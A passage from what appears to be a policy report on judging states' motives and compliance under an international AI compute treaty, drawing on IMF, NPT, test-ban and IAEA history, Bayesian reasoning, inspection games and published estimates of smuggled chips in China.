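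They then paired more than forty countries that had accepted Article VIII with similar countries that had not. Acceptance reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by about 24 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 4 to 43. Pairing can match countries only on measured factors, so it does not fully answer von Stein.

More than a decade later, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, estimated the effect again with a model that makes weaker assumptions. They found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by about 6 points among countries that signed, and that the effect lasted for around ten years. The reduction would have been about 10 points among countries that stayed out, which would have had to change their behavior more. Simmons was therefore right that the promise constrains governments, but von Stein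 was also right that it screens them and that the original estimate was too high.

This looks like the best reading of the evidence, but it only partly applies to compute. Importers know when their government stops them from buying dollars, so a country could not satisfy the IMF while secretly keeping its restrictions. But a government with hidden chips could pass a similar entry test by behaving well at its declared sites. A compute regime's test would have to include something that hidden chips make harder to pass, such as searches for undeclared sites.

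Simmons also found that governments were more likely to accept Article VIII when their neighbours had, so a signature in the middle of a wave is weaker evidence of a government's own motives. Countries that were borrowing from the IMF were over 40% less likely to accept at any given time. Simmons suggests that when a government depends on outside help, investors find it hard to tell whether it is acting from conviction or need, so it has little to gain from sending the signal. A state that joined a compute regime in return for chips would have the same difficulty proving that it cared about the limits.

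#### The same problem in an arms treaty

The NPT is closer to a compute regime, but the evidence is thinner. CSIS describes a 2016 study by Fuhrmann and Lupu, who compared members with non-members that seemed equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member a 1.14% chance. If those rates stayed constant, about half of non-members and a tenth of members would pursue them within ten years. The difference is large, but governments that want a bomb work hard to hide it, and researchers cannot match countries on intentions they have concealed.

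A state's wider treaty record may reveal a little about its motive for joining. *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (Lupu 2013) argues that researchers should estimate which kinds of treaty a state tends to favour before judging how any one treaty affected its behaviour. *Why Do States Join Some Universal Treaties but Not Others?* (Lupu 2016) finds that trade is the most consistent guide to those preferences. Observers of a compute regime should therefore infer little from the signature of a country that depends on trade and joins most treaties, and more from that of a country that usually stays out.

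### How far one decision should change an opinion

Bayes' rule tells an observer how much to change an estimate after seeing new evidence. If A is something a state does and M is a possible motive, then

P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / P(A)

where

- P(M) is how probable the observer thought the motive was beforehand;
- P(A | M) is how probable the action is for a state with that motive;
- P(A) is how probable the action is overall;
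- P(M | A) is how probable the motive is once the observer has seen the action.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is sincere, a 20% chance that it wants to freeze a lead, a 20% chance that it is buying time and a 10% chance that it plans to conceal chips. (A state that joins for rewards, to escape penalties or to watch a rival must also have some plan for its own compute, which could be any of these.) If a light regime requires only declarations, and all four kinds of state are equally likely to join, then P(A | M) equals P(A), and the observer should still put the chance of concealment at 10%.

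Now suppose the regime includes surprise inspections, which the four kinds of state accept with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The overall chance of acceptance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.54. Concealing states account for 0.02 of that, so the chance that an accepting state is concealing is 0.02/0.54, or about 4%.

| Motive | Before | Chance of accepting | If it accepts | If it refuses |
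|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 50% | 0.6 | 56% | 43% |
| Freezing a lead | 20% | 0.6 | 22% | 17% |
| Buying time | 20% | 0.5 | 19% | 22% |
| Concealing | 10% | 0.2 | 4% | 17% |

In the example, refusal raises the chance that a state is concealing something only to about 17%, so a government that treated every refusal as proof of concealment would be wrong about five times out of six. Many states with nothing illegal to hide would also refuse, as Britain did between the wars. The other three kinds of state together refuse 42% of the time, and a concealing state is less than twice as likely to refuse as they are.

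Accepting inspectors also reveals little about which of the three motives that do not involve hidden chips a state has. A state that joins to preserve its lead has as much reason to welcome inspectors as a sincere one, so acceptance raises the chance that the state is sincere only from 50% to 56%.

These probabilities are invented, and two governments could reasonably start from different ones. A government that initially put the probability of concealment at 50%, and kept the other motives in the same proportions, would still put it at 26% after the state accepted. Hawks and doves can therefore reason correctly from the same decision and still disagree about the state's motive.

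The probabilities can also shift once states know how observers interpret their choices. If accepting surprise inspections earns a state a lot of trust, a state that is concealing chips has more reason to accept them. If its probability of accepting rose from 0.2 to 0.5, acceptance would reduce the chance of concealment only from 10% to about 9%. Acceptance remains informative only if inspections are good enough that a state with hidden chips would rather forgo the trust than risk being caught.

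### What each motive predicts a state will ask for

Joining a treaty is a single decision, but states argue over all of its many terms. The table sets out what each motive should lead a state to want. It is inferred from the models and historical cases in the sections on each motive, and nobody has tested it on compute negotiations.

| Motive | Form of limit | Baseline date | Sites covered | Duration | Exit terms |
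|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain a rival | Whatever both sides can check | A recent date that inspectors can confirm | All, with searches for undeclared ones | As long as the danger lasts | Long notice, so that others can respond |
| Freeze a lead | A ratio if the rival is catching up, or a limit that spares its own strengths | When its lead was widest | All of the rival's chips, few of its own laboratories | As long as the rival would otherwise gain | An easy right to withdraw |
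| Buy time | A cap that leaves chip factories and power stations free | Late enough to count what it is building | Data centres, but not factories | Fixed, ending when its preparations are ready | Short notice, with its stocks intact |
| Conceal capacity | Strict limits on the rival | Late enough to move chips first | Declared sites only | Long | Hard for the rival to leave |
| Gain rewards, avoid penalties or watch | Whatever costs it least | Little preference | Few of its own, but many of the rival's if it wants to watch | As long as the benefits continue | Freedom to leave if they stop |

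Several of these motives could lead a state to act in the same way. A state may want an easy exit because it is freezing a lead or buying time, but a sincere state might also want one so that it can respond quickly if its rival cheats. A state that drags out the talks may be hiding chips, or it may be behind its rivals and expect better terms once its factories have improved.

A state that intends to comply and one that intends to hide chips want many of the same terms, including strict limits on the rival, a long treaty and no sudden withdrawals. They differ on searches for hidden chips, which the concealing state fears, although an honest state with embarrassing secrets may also oppose them.

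A combination of terms reveals more about a state's motive than any single term. Under a treaty with tight limits and weak searches, hidden chips would be very valuable and quite unlikely to be found, so a state that asks for both invites suspicion. A state that wants weak searches but loose limits may only be protecting its secrets, since it would gain less from hidden chips. Observers could also propose a trade, such as tighter protection of commercial secrets in return for searches anywhere in the country. An honest state worried about its secrets should find this attractive, so a refusal would be harder to explain innocently.

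What a state gives up to keep a term is better evidence of its motive than its opening demand, which may be only a bargaining position. The United States insisted on continued testing under the ABM Treaty, even though this meant weaker checks. That is good evidence that some officials valued the freedom to test highly, though others who backed the treaty wanted no missile defence at all. A government's demands are often a compromise between people with different motives, so it can be a mistake to look for a single motive behind them.

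The evidence is better for some rows of the table than for others. The naval and missile treaties left detailed records of what leaders and followers wanted. The row on concealment depends more on a simple model, because the Soviet Union's dislike of inspections extended beyond the treaty it cheated on.

### Penalties that keep honest states away

States also bargain over the penalties for breaking the rules. A preference for mild penalties is weak evidence of motive, because honest states can want them too. Inspectors make mistakes, and a harsher penalty does more harm to a state wrongly found in violation.

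The earlier condition for concealment means that a penalty P deters hiding only if it exceeds H(1 − q)/q, where H is what undetected chips are worth and q is the chance of discovery. Now let V be what an honest state gains from membership, after its costs, and let f be the chance that the regime wrongly punishes it. The honest state will join only if V is greater than fP. A penalty that deters cheats without driving away honest members must therefore satisfy

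H(1 − q)/q < P < V/f

With H at 10 and q at 25%, the penalty has to exceed 30. If V is 2 and f is 5%, it also has to stay below 40, so any penalty between 30 and 40 works. If f is 10%, the upper limit drops to 20 and no penalty can meet both conditions. With f still at 10%, raising q to 40% allows any penalty between 15 and 20. In this case, better inspection helps more than harsher penalties because it deters cheating without frightening other states, provided that the inspection methods do not expose too much.

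Harsher penalties might leave a regime with worse members. Among honest states, those with chaotic records are the most likely to stay away, because they could not easily disprove a false charge. A state that is confident no one will find what it is hiding has less reason to fear the penalties.

States will accept tough penalties when membership is worth enough to them. Downs and colleagues cite the world trade rules as an example. Under the old system, a government could block a ruling against it, and members had authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made authorisation automatic unless every member objected. States could not be expected to accept similar penalties in a compute regime that offered them little.

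### Deals made when motives are least clear

The amount of monitoring in an agreement also reflects what each side believes about the other. In *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book that draws on about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, Vaynman argues that states are more likely to reach agreements when political upheaval makes them less certain about a rival. Such upheaval includes a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or street unrest.

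The effect of this doubt depends on what the two sides expected of each other beforehand. States that trusted each other to hold back did not need a treaty, but when they become less sure, they "hedge" by signing one with light monitoring. States that expected each other to cheat saw no point in a treaty, but when they become less sure, they may decide that one is worth "risking", though only with heavy monitoring.

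Some invented numbers show why. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state with no monitoring, 9.5 with light monitoring and 7 with heavy monitoring, which costs more and exposes more. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 with no monitoring, 8 with light and 3 with heavy. The average results are:

| Chance that the rival keeps its word | No monitoring | Light | Heavy | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
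| 98% | 9.4 | 9.2 | 6.8 | Informal restraint |
| 80% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | Lightly monitored deal |
| 40% | −8.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | Heavily monitored deal |
| 10% | −17.0 | −6.3 | −2.0 | No deal |

A state hedges when its confidence that a rival will comply drops from 98% to 80%, and takes risks when that confidence rises from 10% to 40%. In the second case, it still thinks the rival will probably cheat, so a state can sign without trusting its rival.

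Vaynman thinks doubts on both sides probably helped Reagan and Gorbachev reach the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued about how much verification to demand because they could not agree on whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 elections. The two leaders signed the treaty that December.

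If this is right, strict inspections suggest that the members distrusted each other when they signed, but they are not evidence that any member has something to hide. However, upheaval does not reduce what inspectors might expose, so the transparency–security trade-off could still prevent a heavily monitored deal between the United States and China.

The "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi agreed to in November 2026 do not fit either path well, since the two governments distrust each other yet reported no monitoring. A simple explanation, based on the argument about depth, is that the guardrails require so little that neither side would gain much by ignoring them.

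Political change also continues after a state signs a treaty. Warren and co-authors found that shifts in a government's partisan orientation, to the left or right, affected how well countries complied with Article VIII. CSIS suggests that something similar could happen under the NPT, where one set of leaders might join sincerely and their successors might want a bomb. The successors may still stay in the treaty, because expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. Nothing the state said or asked for when it signed would have revealed this later motive for staying.

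## Inferring compliance from what a member does

After a state joins, other governments can judge it by its conduct as well as by its signature and the terms it asked for. They can look at what it declares, whether it admits inspectors or delays them, and which AI models it releases, and they sometimes learn more from people who work on its AI. Little of this evidence proves anything by itself, because most suspicious acts could have an innocent or a guilty explanation, and observers have to decide which is more likely.

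| What observers see | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips do not match production, sales, power use or construction | Chips in storage or transit, scrapped chips, different counting rules | An undeclared data centre | Serial numbers, customs records, a visit |
| The state refuses or delays access | Military or commercial secrets that have nothing to do with the rule | Time to move or disguise something | An offer of narrower access that protects the secret |
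| A released model seems too good for the declared compute | Better methods, copying from other models, chips rented abroad | An undeclared training run | Records that let inspectors repeat part of the training |
| An employee alleges a violation, or researchers stop publishing | A grudge or a mistake, or ordinary commercial secrecy | A secret project | Separate reports from people who do not know each other |

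A gap in the chip count can be hard to interpret even when it is large. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that the US government blacklisted in November, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but under Epoch AI's model it is also possible that none did.

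Power use is a useful check on a declaration because large data centres need so much of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. But cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites official figures that put the combined capacity of 137 mines in the United States at more than 10,000 megawatts. A state could also generate power off the grid. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much electricity as a data centre with 100,000 H100s needs.

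Released models are weaker evidence. Suppose a country declares that it trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its rivals think a model that good should have needed three times as much. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, a one-year lead in methods could explain the whole gap. A government can also keep a model secret, so the absence of suspicious releases is not very reassuring.

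People may be the best source of information about a well-hidden project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work alongside technical monitoring, partly because governments could start using them with little preparation. It is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each insider had a 0.1% chance of talking in a given year, a project with 100 insiders would have about a 10% chance of exposure each year, and one with 500 would have about a 39% chance. However, this assumes that people decide independently, and fear can keep a whole workforce from talking. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union ran biological weapons work at dozens of sites for seventeen years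 before a defector revealed its scale.

### How much an obstruction should count

Outsiders could interpret Soviet encryption of missile test data as either innocent or a sign of cheating. During test flights, missiles send measurements back to the ground by radio, and American satellites and ground stations intercepted these signals from Soviet tests. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* reports that the Soviet Union began encrypting them in the mid-1970s, after its spies learned how much the satellites could pick up. The SALT II agreement allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, but did not clearly define when it did. In January 1984 President Reagan put Soviet encryption on a list of alleged treaty violations.

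The signals helped American analysts estimate how much weight a missile could carry, which SALT II limited. They also helped them estimate its accuracy, which the agreement did not limit but any military would want to hide. The Soviet Union therefore had reason to encrypt the signals whether or not it was keeping to the limits.

The strength of an observation as evidence of cheating depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the state is cheating than if it is not. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a member of a compute regime is cheating, so the odds are 1 to 9. The member then turns inspectors away from a site. If a cheating state would do this 60% of the time and an honest but secretive state 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%.

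The same refusal from a more open state would be much stronger evidence of cheating. If an honest, open state would turn inspectors away only 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 12 and the probability of cheating rises to 57%. Observers therefore need to know how a state usually responds to foreigners' requests for access, including requests unrelated to AI.

Repeated refusals are easy to overcount. Two independent refusals, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the probability from 10% to about 31%. If both refusals instead came from one defence ministry that refuses everyone, the second would add almost nothing.

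A treaty can make refusals more informative. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make non-cooperation itself a violation. Honest states would then try harder to find a form of access they could accept. If they refused only 10% of the time and cheats still refused 50%, a refusal would raise the estimated probability that a state is cheating from 10% to 36%. But an honest state with a real secret might have to choose between exposing it and breaking the treaty.

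### What clean years are worth

A run of clean inspections should lower suspicion, but by how much depends on how likely inspectors are to find a violation. Suppose again that the observer starts at 10%, and that monitors have a 30% chance each year of catching a cheat. A cheat would get through five years with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Five clean years therefore lower the probability of cheating to

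0.1 × 0.17 / (0.1 × 0.17 + 0.9)

which is about 2%. If the yearly chance of detection is only 5%, a cheat gets through five years 77% of the time, and the probability falls only to about 8%. Getting it down to 1% would take about seven clean years with the better monitoring and 47 with the worse.

Even this may be too generous, because it assumes that a cheat who escapes detection one year could be caught the next. Some hiding places might be out of the monitors' reach. If half of all cheats used such places, no number of clean years could bring the probability that a member is cheating below about 5%. A government that reports ten years without a violation should also explain what its monitors could have found.

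### Counting chips nobody has declared

Analysts are already trying to measure undeclared compute without a treaty to help them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100 chips from legal supply chains. Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the largest case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, but specifically alleged only that $510 million of it reached China.

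The other method multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each handles in a year. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024. The number of chips per seller is much less certain, and Epoch AI mostly uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 a year.

The diversion method gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and the market method about 700,000. These estimates are fairly close, but each depends on a guess about what investigators have missed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of diversion, with a median of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any discount for false allegations, the 300,000 H100e in known cases would imply a total of 375,000 if 80% had been detected and 3 million if only 10% had.

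ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count everything. It reaches a median of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese users reach remotely | 1,026,000 |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked from the demand side, estimating how much compute China would need to train and run its known models. The two analysts compared results only after they had finished, and their numbers were nearly the same. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that its figure is correct to within an order of magnitude. While the work was under way, news of the Supermicro case alone raised its median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

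ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling overlap, with ChinaTalk's lower figure well within Epoch AI's range. But both build on an earlier CNAS estimate for 2024, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. If CNAS misjudged the market, both could be wrong in the same direction.

These ranges are too wide to check a declaration closely. *AI 2040* describes a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's range is more than twice that wide. China could leave a project of this size out of its declaration and still give a total that outsiders found believable.

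An honest declaration could also look false because of how China counted. About 1 million of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate are in other countries. If China declared only the 1.8 million on its own territory, its declaration would be correct under a rule that counted chips by location but about 1 million too low under one that counted them by user.

Unclear units cause similar trouble. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. (A petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations.) If the official was counting 16-bit operations, this is about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so if the official was counting 8-bit operations, the total is only about 800,000 H100e, and about half the chips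 in ChinaTalk's figure would seem to be missing.

A treaty would settle the definitions and give monitors factory and customs records that Epoch AI and ChinaTalk never had. It could also make some evidence harder to find. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise and talk to reporters. A government hiding chips from inspectors would not want such an open market, and would probably move the chips through its own agencies.

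### How small a data centre could escape notice

Counting chips can show that some are missing, but inspectors still have to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders are unlikely to spot a data centre smaller than about 10,000 H100e, or roughly 10 megawatts, even if its owner is not trying to hide it.

A site of this size is recognisable by its cooling equipment. It needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which look out of place beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100e, a site can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. At 100 H100e, the installation fits in a 12-metre container and can't be identified from the outside.

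Koopmanschap and Barten treat the 10,000 H100e figure cautiously because it relies on a single open-source analysis, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may be able to find sites smaller than 10,000 H100e, and a state that worked at concealment might hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though those at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

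The amount of compute a site can hold without satellites detecting it will probably rise as chips improve, unless inspection improves too. Satellites detect cooling equipment, so whether they can spot a site depends mainly on its power use. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year as the year before. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100e today could hold more than 100,000 in five years and look much the same from above.

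A state could also split its hidden chips among many small sites. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work warns that monitoring large data centres gives cheats a reason to spread training runs across smaller ones. Hiding 500,000 H100e at about 9,000 per site would take 56 sites, each needing power, staff and deliveries. If each site had a 2% chance of being exposed in a year, monitors would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one, but only about 11% if the chance per site were 0.2%. One discovery might also lead to others through shared suppliers.

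### The inspection game

So far, we have treated the chance of detection as fixed. In practice, whether a state cheats depends partly on how often it expects others to inspect, and how often they inspect depends partly on whether they expect it to cheat. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

In the simplest version, a state gains b if it breaks the rules undetected and loses f if inspectors catch it. An inspection costs the other side c and prevents a loss of L if the state has broken the rules. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, and an inspection always finds a violation if there is one.

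Neither side can settle on a predictable choice. If inspectors always came, the state would never cheat and inspecting would waste money, but if they never came, the state would always cheat and inspecting would be worthwhile again. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other no better option.

Let p be the probability of an inspection. By the earlier condition for hiding chips, a state that cheats just breaks even when

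p = b/(b + f)

Let v be the probability of a violation. An inspection averts vL on average and costs c, so it just pays for itself when

v = c/L

When b = 10, f = 30, c = 1 and L = 20, inspections take place 25% of the time and violations 5% of the time. The table shows the effect of changing one value.

| Change | Inspections | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
| The penalty rises from 30 to 70 | 12.5% | 5% |
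| The cost of an inspection halves | 25% | 2.5% |
| An inspection finds only half of violations | 50% | 10% |

In theory, a much harsher penalty does not reduce violations. It makes cheating less attractive, so the other side inspects less often, and the state ends up just as willing to cheat as before. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the paradox of penalties and reviews the research on it. In laboratory experiments, harsher penalties reduce inspections, but offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts.

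Harsh penalties therefore probably have some use, but making inspections better and less burdensome is a more reliable way to reduce cheating. Part of the burden is the diplomatic row an inspection starts, so equipment that protects the host's secrets could help by making governments less reluctant to ask for a visit. Inspections also need to come early, because late detection lowers L, which makes violations more common.

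The paradox arises only if inspectors can choose to inspect less often. If a treaty commits them in advance to inspecting more than 25% of the time, the state in the example does best to comply, and a harsher penalty lowers the inspection rate needed. It would therefore be better for a compute treaty to set a minimum rate than to leave the rate to governments that may lose interest after a few quiet years. However, a state that worries about spies will also want the treaty to limit how often inspectors can visit.

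### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year was about such a maximum. Earthquakes can look like underground explosions on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious events.

In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) wrote that the United States had first insisted on between 12 and 20 inspections, then lowered its demand to between 8 and 10. Khrushchev thought an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered between two and four. Dean denied it, and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that no interpreter was present at those conversations. Khrushchev told Kennedy that he thought inspection unnecessary and had agreed to two or three visits only to get a deal.

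The American figure had some technical basis. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) records that at a White House meeting on 18 February 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed that there would be about 60 suspicious events a year. He thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant secret test. CIA director John McCone disagreed because he believed that, with careful planning, the Soviets could carry out a useful series of tests undetected.

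A rough calculation shows what the two sides were arguing over. If inspectors chose at random among 60 suspicious events and one was a secret test, three visits would have a 5% chance of finding it and seven would have a 12% chance. If five were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 23% with three visits and 47% with seven. Real inspectors would do better, because seismologists and spies would direct them to the most suspicious events.

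Seven visits are better than three, but whether either is enough depends on the state's gains and penalties. With those in the inspection game above, any chance of detection over 25% would deter a state, so seven visits would prevent the series of tests and three would narrowly fail. If the penalty were 35 instead of 30, the threshold would fall to 22% and three visits would also work. The answer also depends on whether a single test matters. According to McCone, the official American position was that anything less than a series would not be meaningful.

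Kennedy treated the figure partly as a question of timing. In his spring 1963 *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, he advised against a sudden new offer because Khrushchev, busy with China and troubles at home, might reject it. He preferred a more flexible quota, which would cover several years or let a government save some of one year's visits for later. Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a quota covering several years to Khrushchev in an April letter, which the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces. They wrote that the difference between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve".

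They never resolved it. In July Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections altogether, which ended hopes of a ban on underground tests.

An inspection quota could be useful for monitoring compute. A country is likely to have many buildings that might be hidden data centres, but only a few worth visiting. A quota covering several years would let inspectors save visits for a year when more sites look suspicious, and a cheating state could not relax once inspectors had made a certain number of visits that year.

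### Who decides what is adequate?

In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, a dissertation on the history of the test ban talks, Gallagher (1990) argues that better instruments did not end the dispute because judging whether others are cooperating is a political problem in its own right. Governments agree on verification when the people who matter want a treaty and think that workable checks will not cost too much. People who do not want a treaty make the technical problems worse to block it.

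Daley draws on Gallagher's work to describe one such dispute, over whether a nuclear test ban could be verified. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how easily a state could dig the cavity and hide the work. Opponents of a ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and concluded that no ban was verifiable. Supporters stressed how difficult such cheating would be and what would happen to a state caught doing it. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither side's standard for verification followed from the science alone.

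Daley expects the same fight over compute, where there will always be some way to cheat that the monitors have not ruled out. To make claims about these gaps harder to exploit, Daley wants the two sides to agree in advance on which cheating methods to test, and to have independent teams repeat the tests and publish uncertainty ranges where they safely can. This would help when people honestly disagree about what the monitors can detect, but it would do little to persuade a senator or general who opposes the treaty for other reasons.

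Demanding certainty can also make verification too burdensome to accept. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower that each choose whether to pause their AI programmes. In that model, a country accepts verification only if the burden, in money and exposed secrets, is no greater than what it gains from mutual restraint compared with a race. If restraint is worth 10 more than racing, a system with a burden of 12 is not worth accepting, however accurate it is. A government that expects to win the race will find almost any verification too burdensome. It could then reject the treaty as unverifiable when its real objection is to restraint.

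### When governments look away

Supporters of a treaty can be biased too. Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that democratic governments overlook violations because they do not want to admit that a treaty they promoted has failed. Dodge thinks the United States would usually be safer without such treaties, and the paper is one-sided, but some of its evidence is hard to dismiss.

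In the 1930s Germany announced that its new battleship *Bismarck* displaced 35,000 tons, but the true figure was 41,700. Thomas Phillips, who directed the British Admiralty's plans division and had helped negotiate the naval treaty with Germany, said that Britain's main protection against such cheating was "the good faith of the signatories". The Admiralty at first rejected its own intelligence service's higher estimates, even after the British had sunk the ship and questioned the survivors.

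A more recent example is New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. In early 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections, and that the department could not certify Russian compliance. A senior official, Bonnie Jenkins, nevertheless said that the United States was not seeing any evidence of noncompliance. Dodge reasonably objects that such evidence would be hard to get once the inspections had stopped. For the same reason, years without a detected violation mean little when detection is weak.

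Dodge's other cases fit the charge less well. American officials discovered a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Reagan administration declared it a violation of the ABM Treaty two years later. Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014, repeated the accusation every year until 2018 and withdrew in 2019. New Paradigms Forum's *The Politics of Arms Control* counts more than 30 meetings with senior Russian officials about that violation under two presidents. Washington noticed both violations and complained about them, but it had no good way to make Moscow stop.

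The United States exceeded the limits of the 1922 naval treaty with two of its aircraft carriers, so the record does not fully support Dodge's claim that democracies keep their treaties and autocracies do not. A government that wants to leave a treaty is also tempted to treat every doubtful case as proof of cheating.

Failing to respond to a violation matters more than failing to notice it. Dodge quotes Fred Iklé, later a senior official in Reagan's Defense Department, who argued that the political and military consequences of a violation after its detection are what count. If a state in the inspection game expects others to impose the penalty of 30 for only one in three detected violations, the expected penalty falls to 10, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating doubles from 25% to 50%.

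Even a government that is willing to respond has to decide how sure it needs to be. A working paper on verification from Deep Cuts treats the detection of illegal activity as a mostly technical question, but says that deciding whether an activity is illegal, and what to do about it, is largely political. Part of that choice is how to weigh two possible mistakes. If acting against an innocent state would cost A, and failing to act against a cheat would cost M, a government should act when the probability of cheating is above

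A/(A + M)

Suppose M is 20. An unnecessary request for a short-notice visit might do 1 unit of harm, so a suspicion of 5% is enough to justify making a request. Wrongly abandoning the treaty might do 30 units of harm, so leaving would require a suspicion of 60%. If suspicion of a member rises from 10% to 18% after it turns inspectors away, it should expect another request for a visit, but the other members should stay in the treaty.

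Daley recommends graduated consequences of this kind, such as tougher inspections or the suspension of access to markets. They would let governments act on suspicion without waiting for proof, which may never come, and without wrecking a treaty over a misunderstanding. The parties would have to agree on the steps before anyone was under suspicion, because afterwards the accused state would demand proof and its rivals might accept very little evidence.

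## Three states judged by their behaviour: South Africa, North Korea and Iraq

In the early 1990s, nuclear inspectors had to judge South Africa, North Korea and Iraq at almost the same time. All three had joined the NPT, and each owed the IAEA a complete list of its nuclear material. The inspectors got South Africa and North Korea largely right, even though South Africa hid its past from them and North Korea shut them out. They missed Iraq's bomb programme until the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq then destroyed its forbidden weapons, but the United States invaded in 2003, largely because it believed Iraq still had them.

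### South Africa, 1991–93

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and made the uranium core for a seventh when its government stopped production in November 1989. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), in February 1990 the president ordered officials to dismantle them all. By 6 September 1991 they had melted down the uranium and returned it to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation. The agreement that let the IAEA inspect came into force ten days later.

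The treaty obliged South Africa to declare the uranium but not to explain what it had been for. Its declaration that October therefore included the material from the bombs without mentioning the bombs themselves. Inspectors soon suspected a weapons programme, because a country without one had little use for so much weapons-grade uranium metal. But other governments had asked them to establish whether the declaration was complete.

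The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) explains how they began. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion, and an enrichment plant concentrates it. All the uranium-235 that enters the plant must end up in the enriched product, the depleted uranium left behind, or losses. If South Africa had secretly kept some of the product, the amounts should not add up.

The plant's figures did not add up, but that proved little. Its managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully, but the depleted uranium was worth so little that they had never set up a proper system for measuring it. Small errors in that measurement matter because nearly all the natural uranium a plant takes in comes out as depleted uranium. For example, 100 tonnes of natural uranium contains about 710 kg of uranium-235. If the managers thought the depleted uranium from it contained 0.40% uranium-235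 and the true figure was 0.38%, about 20 kg more uranium-235 went into the product than they recorded, which is close to the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

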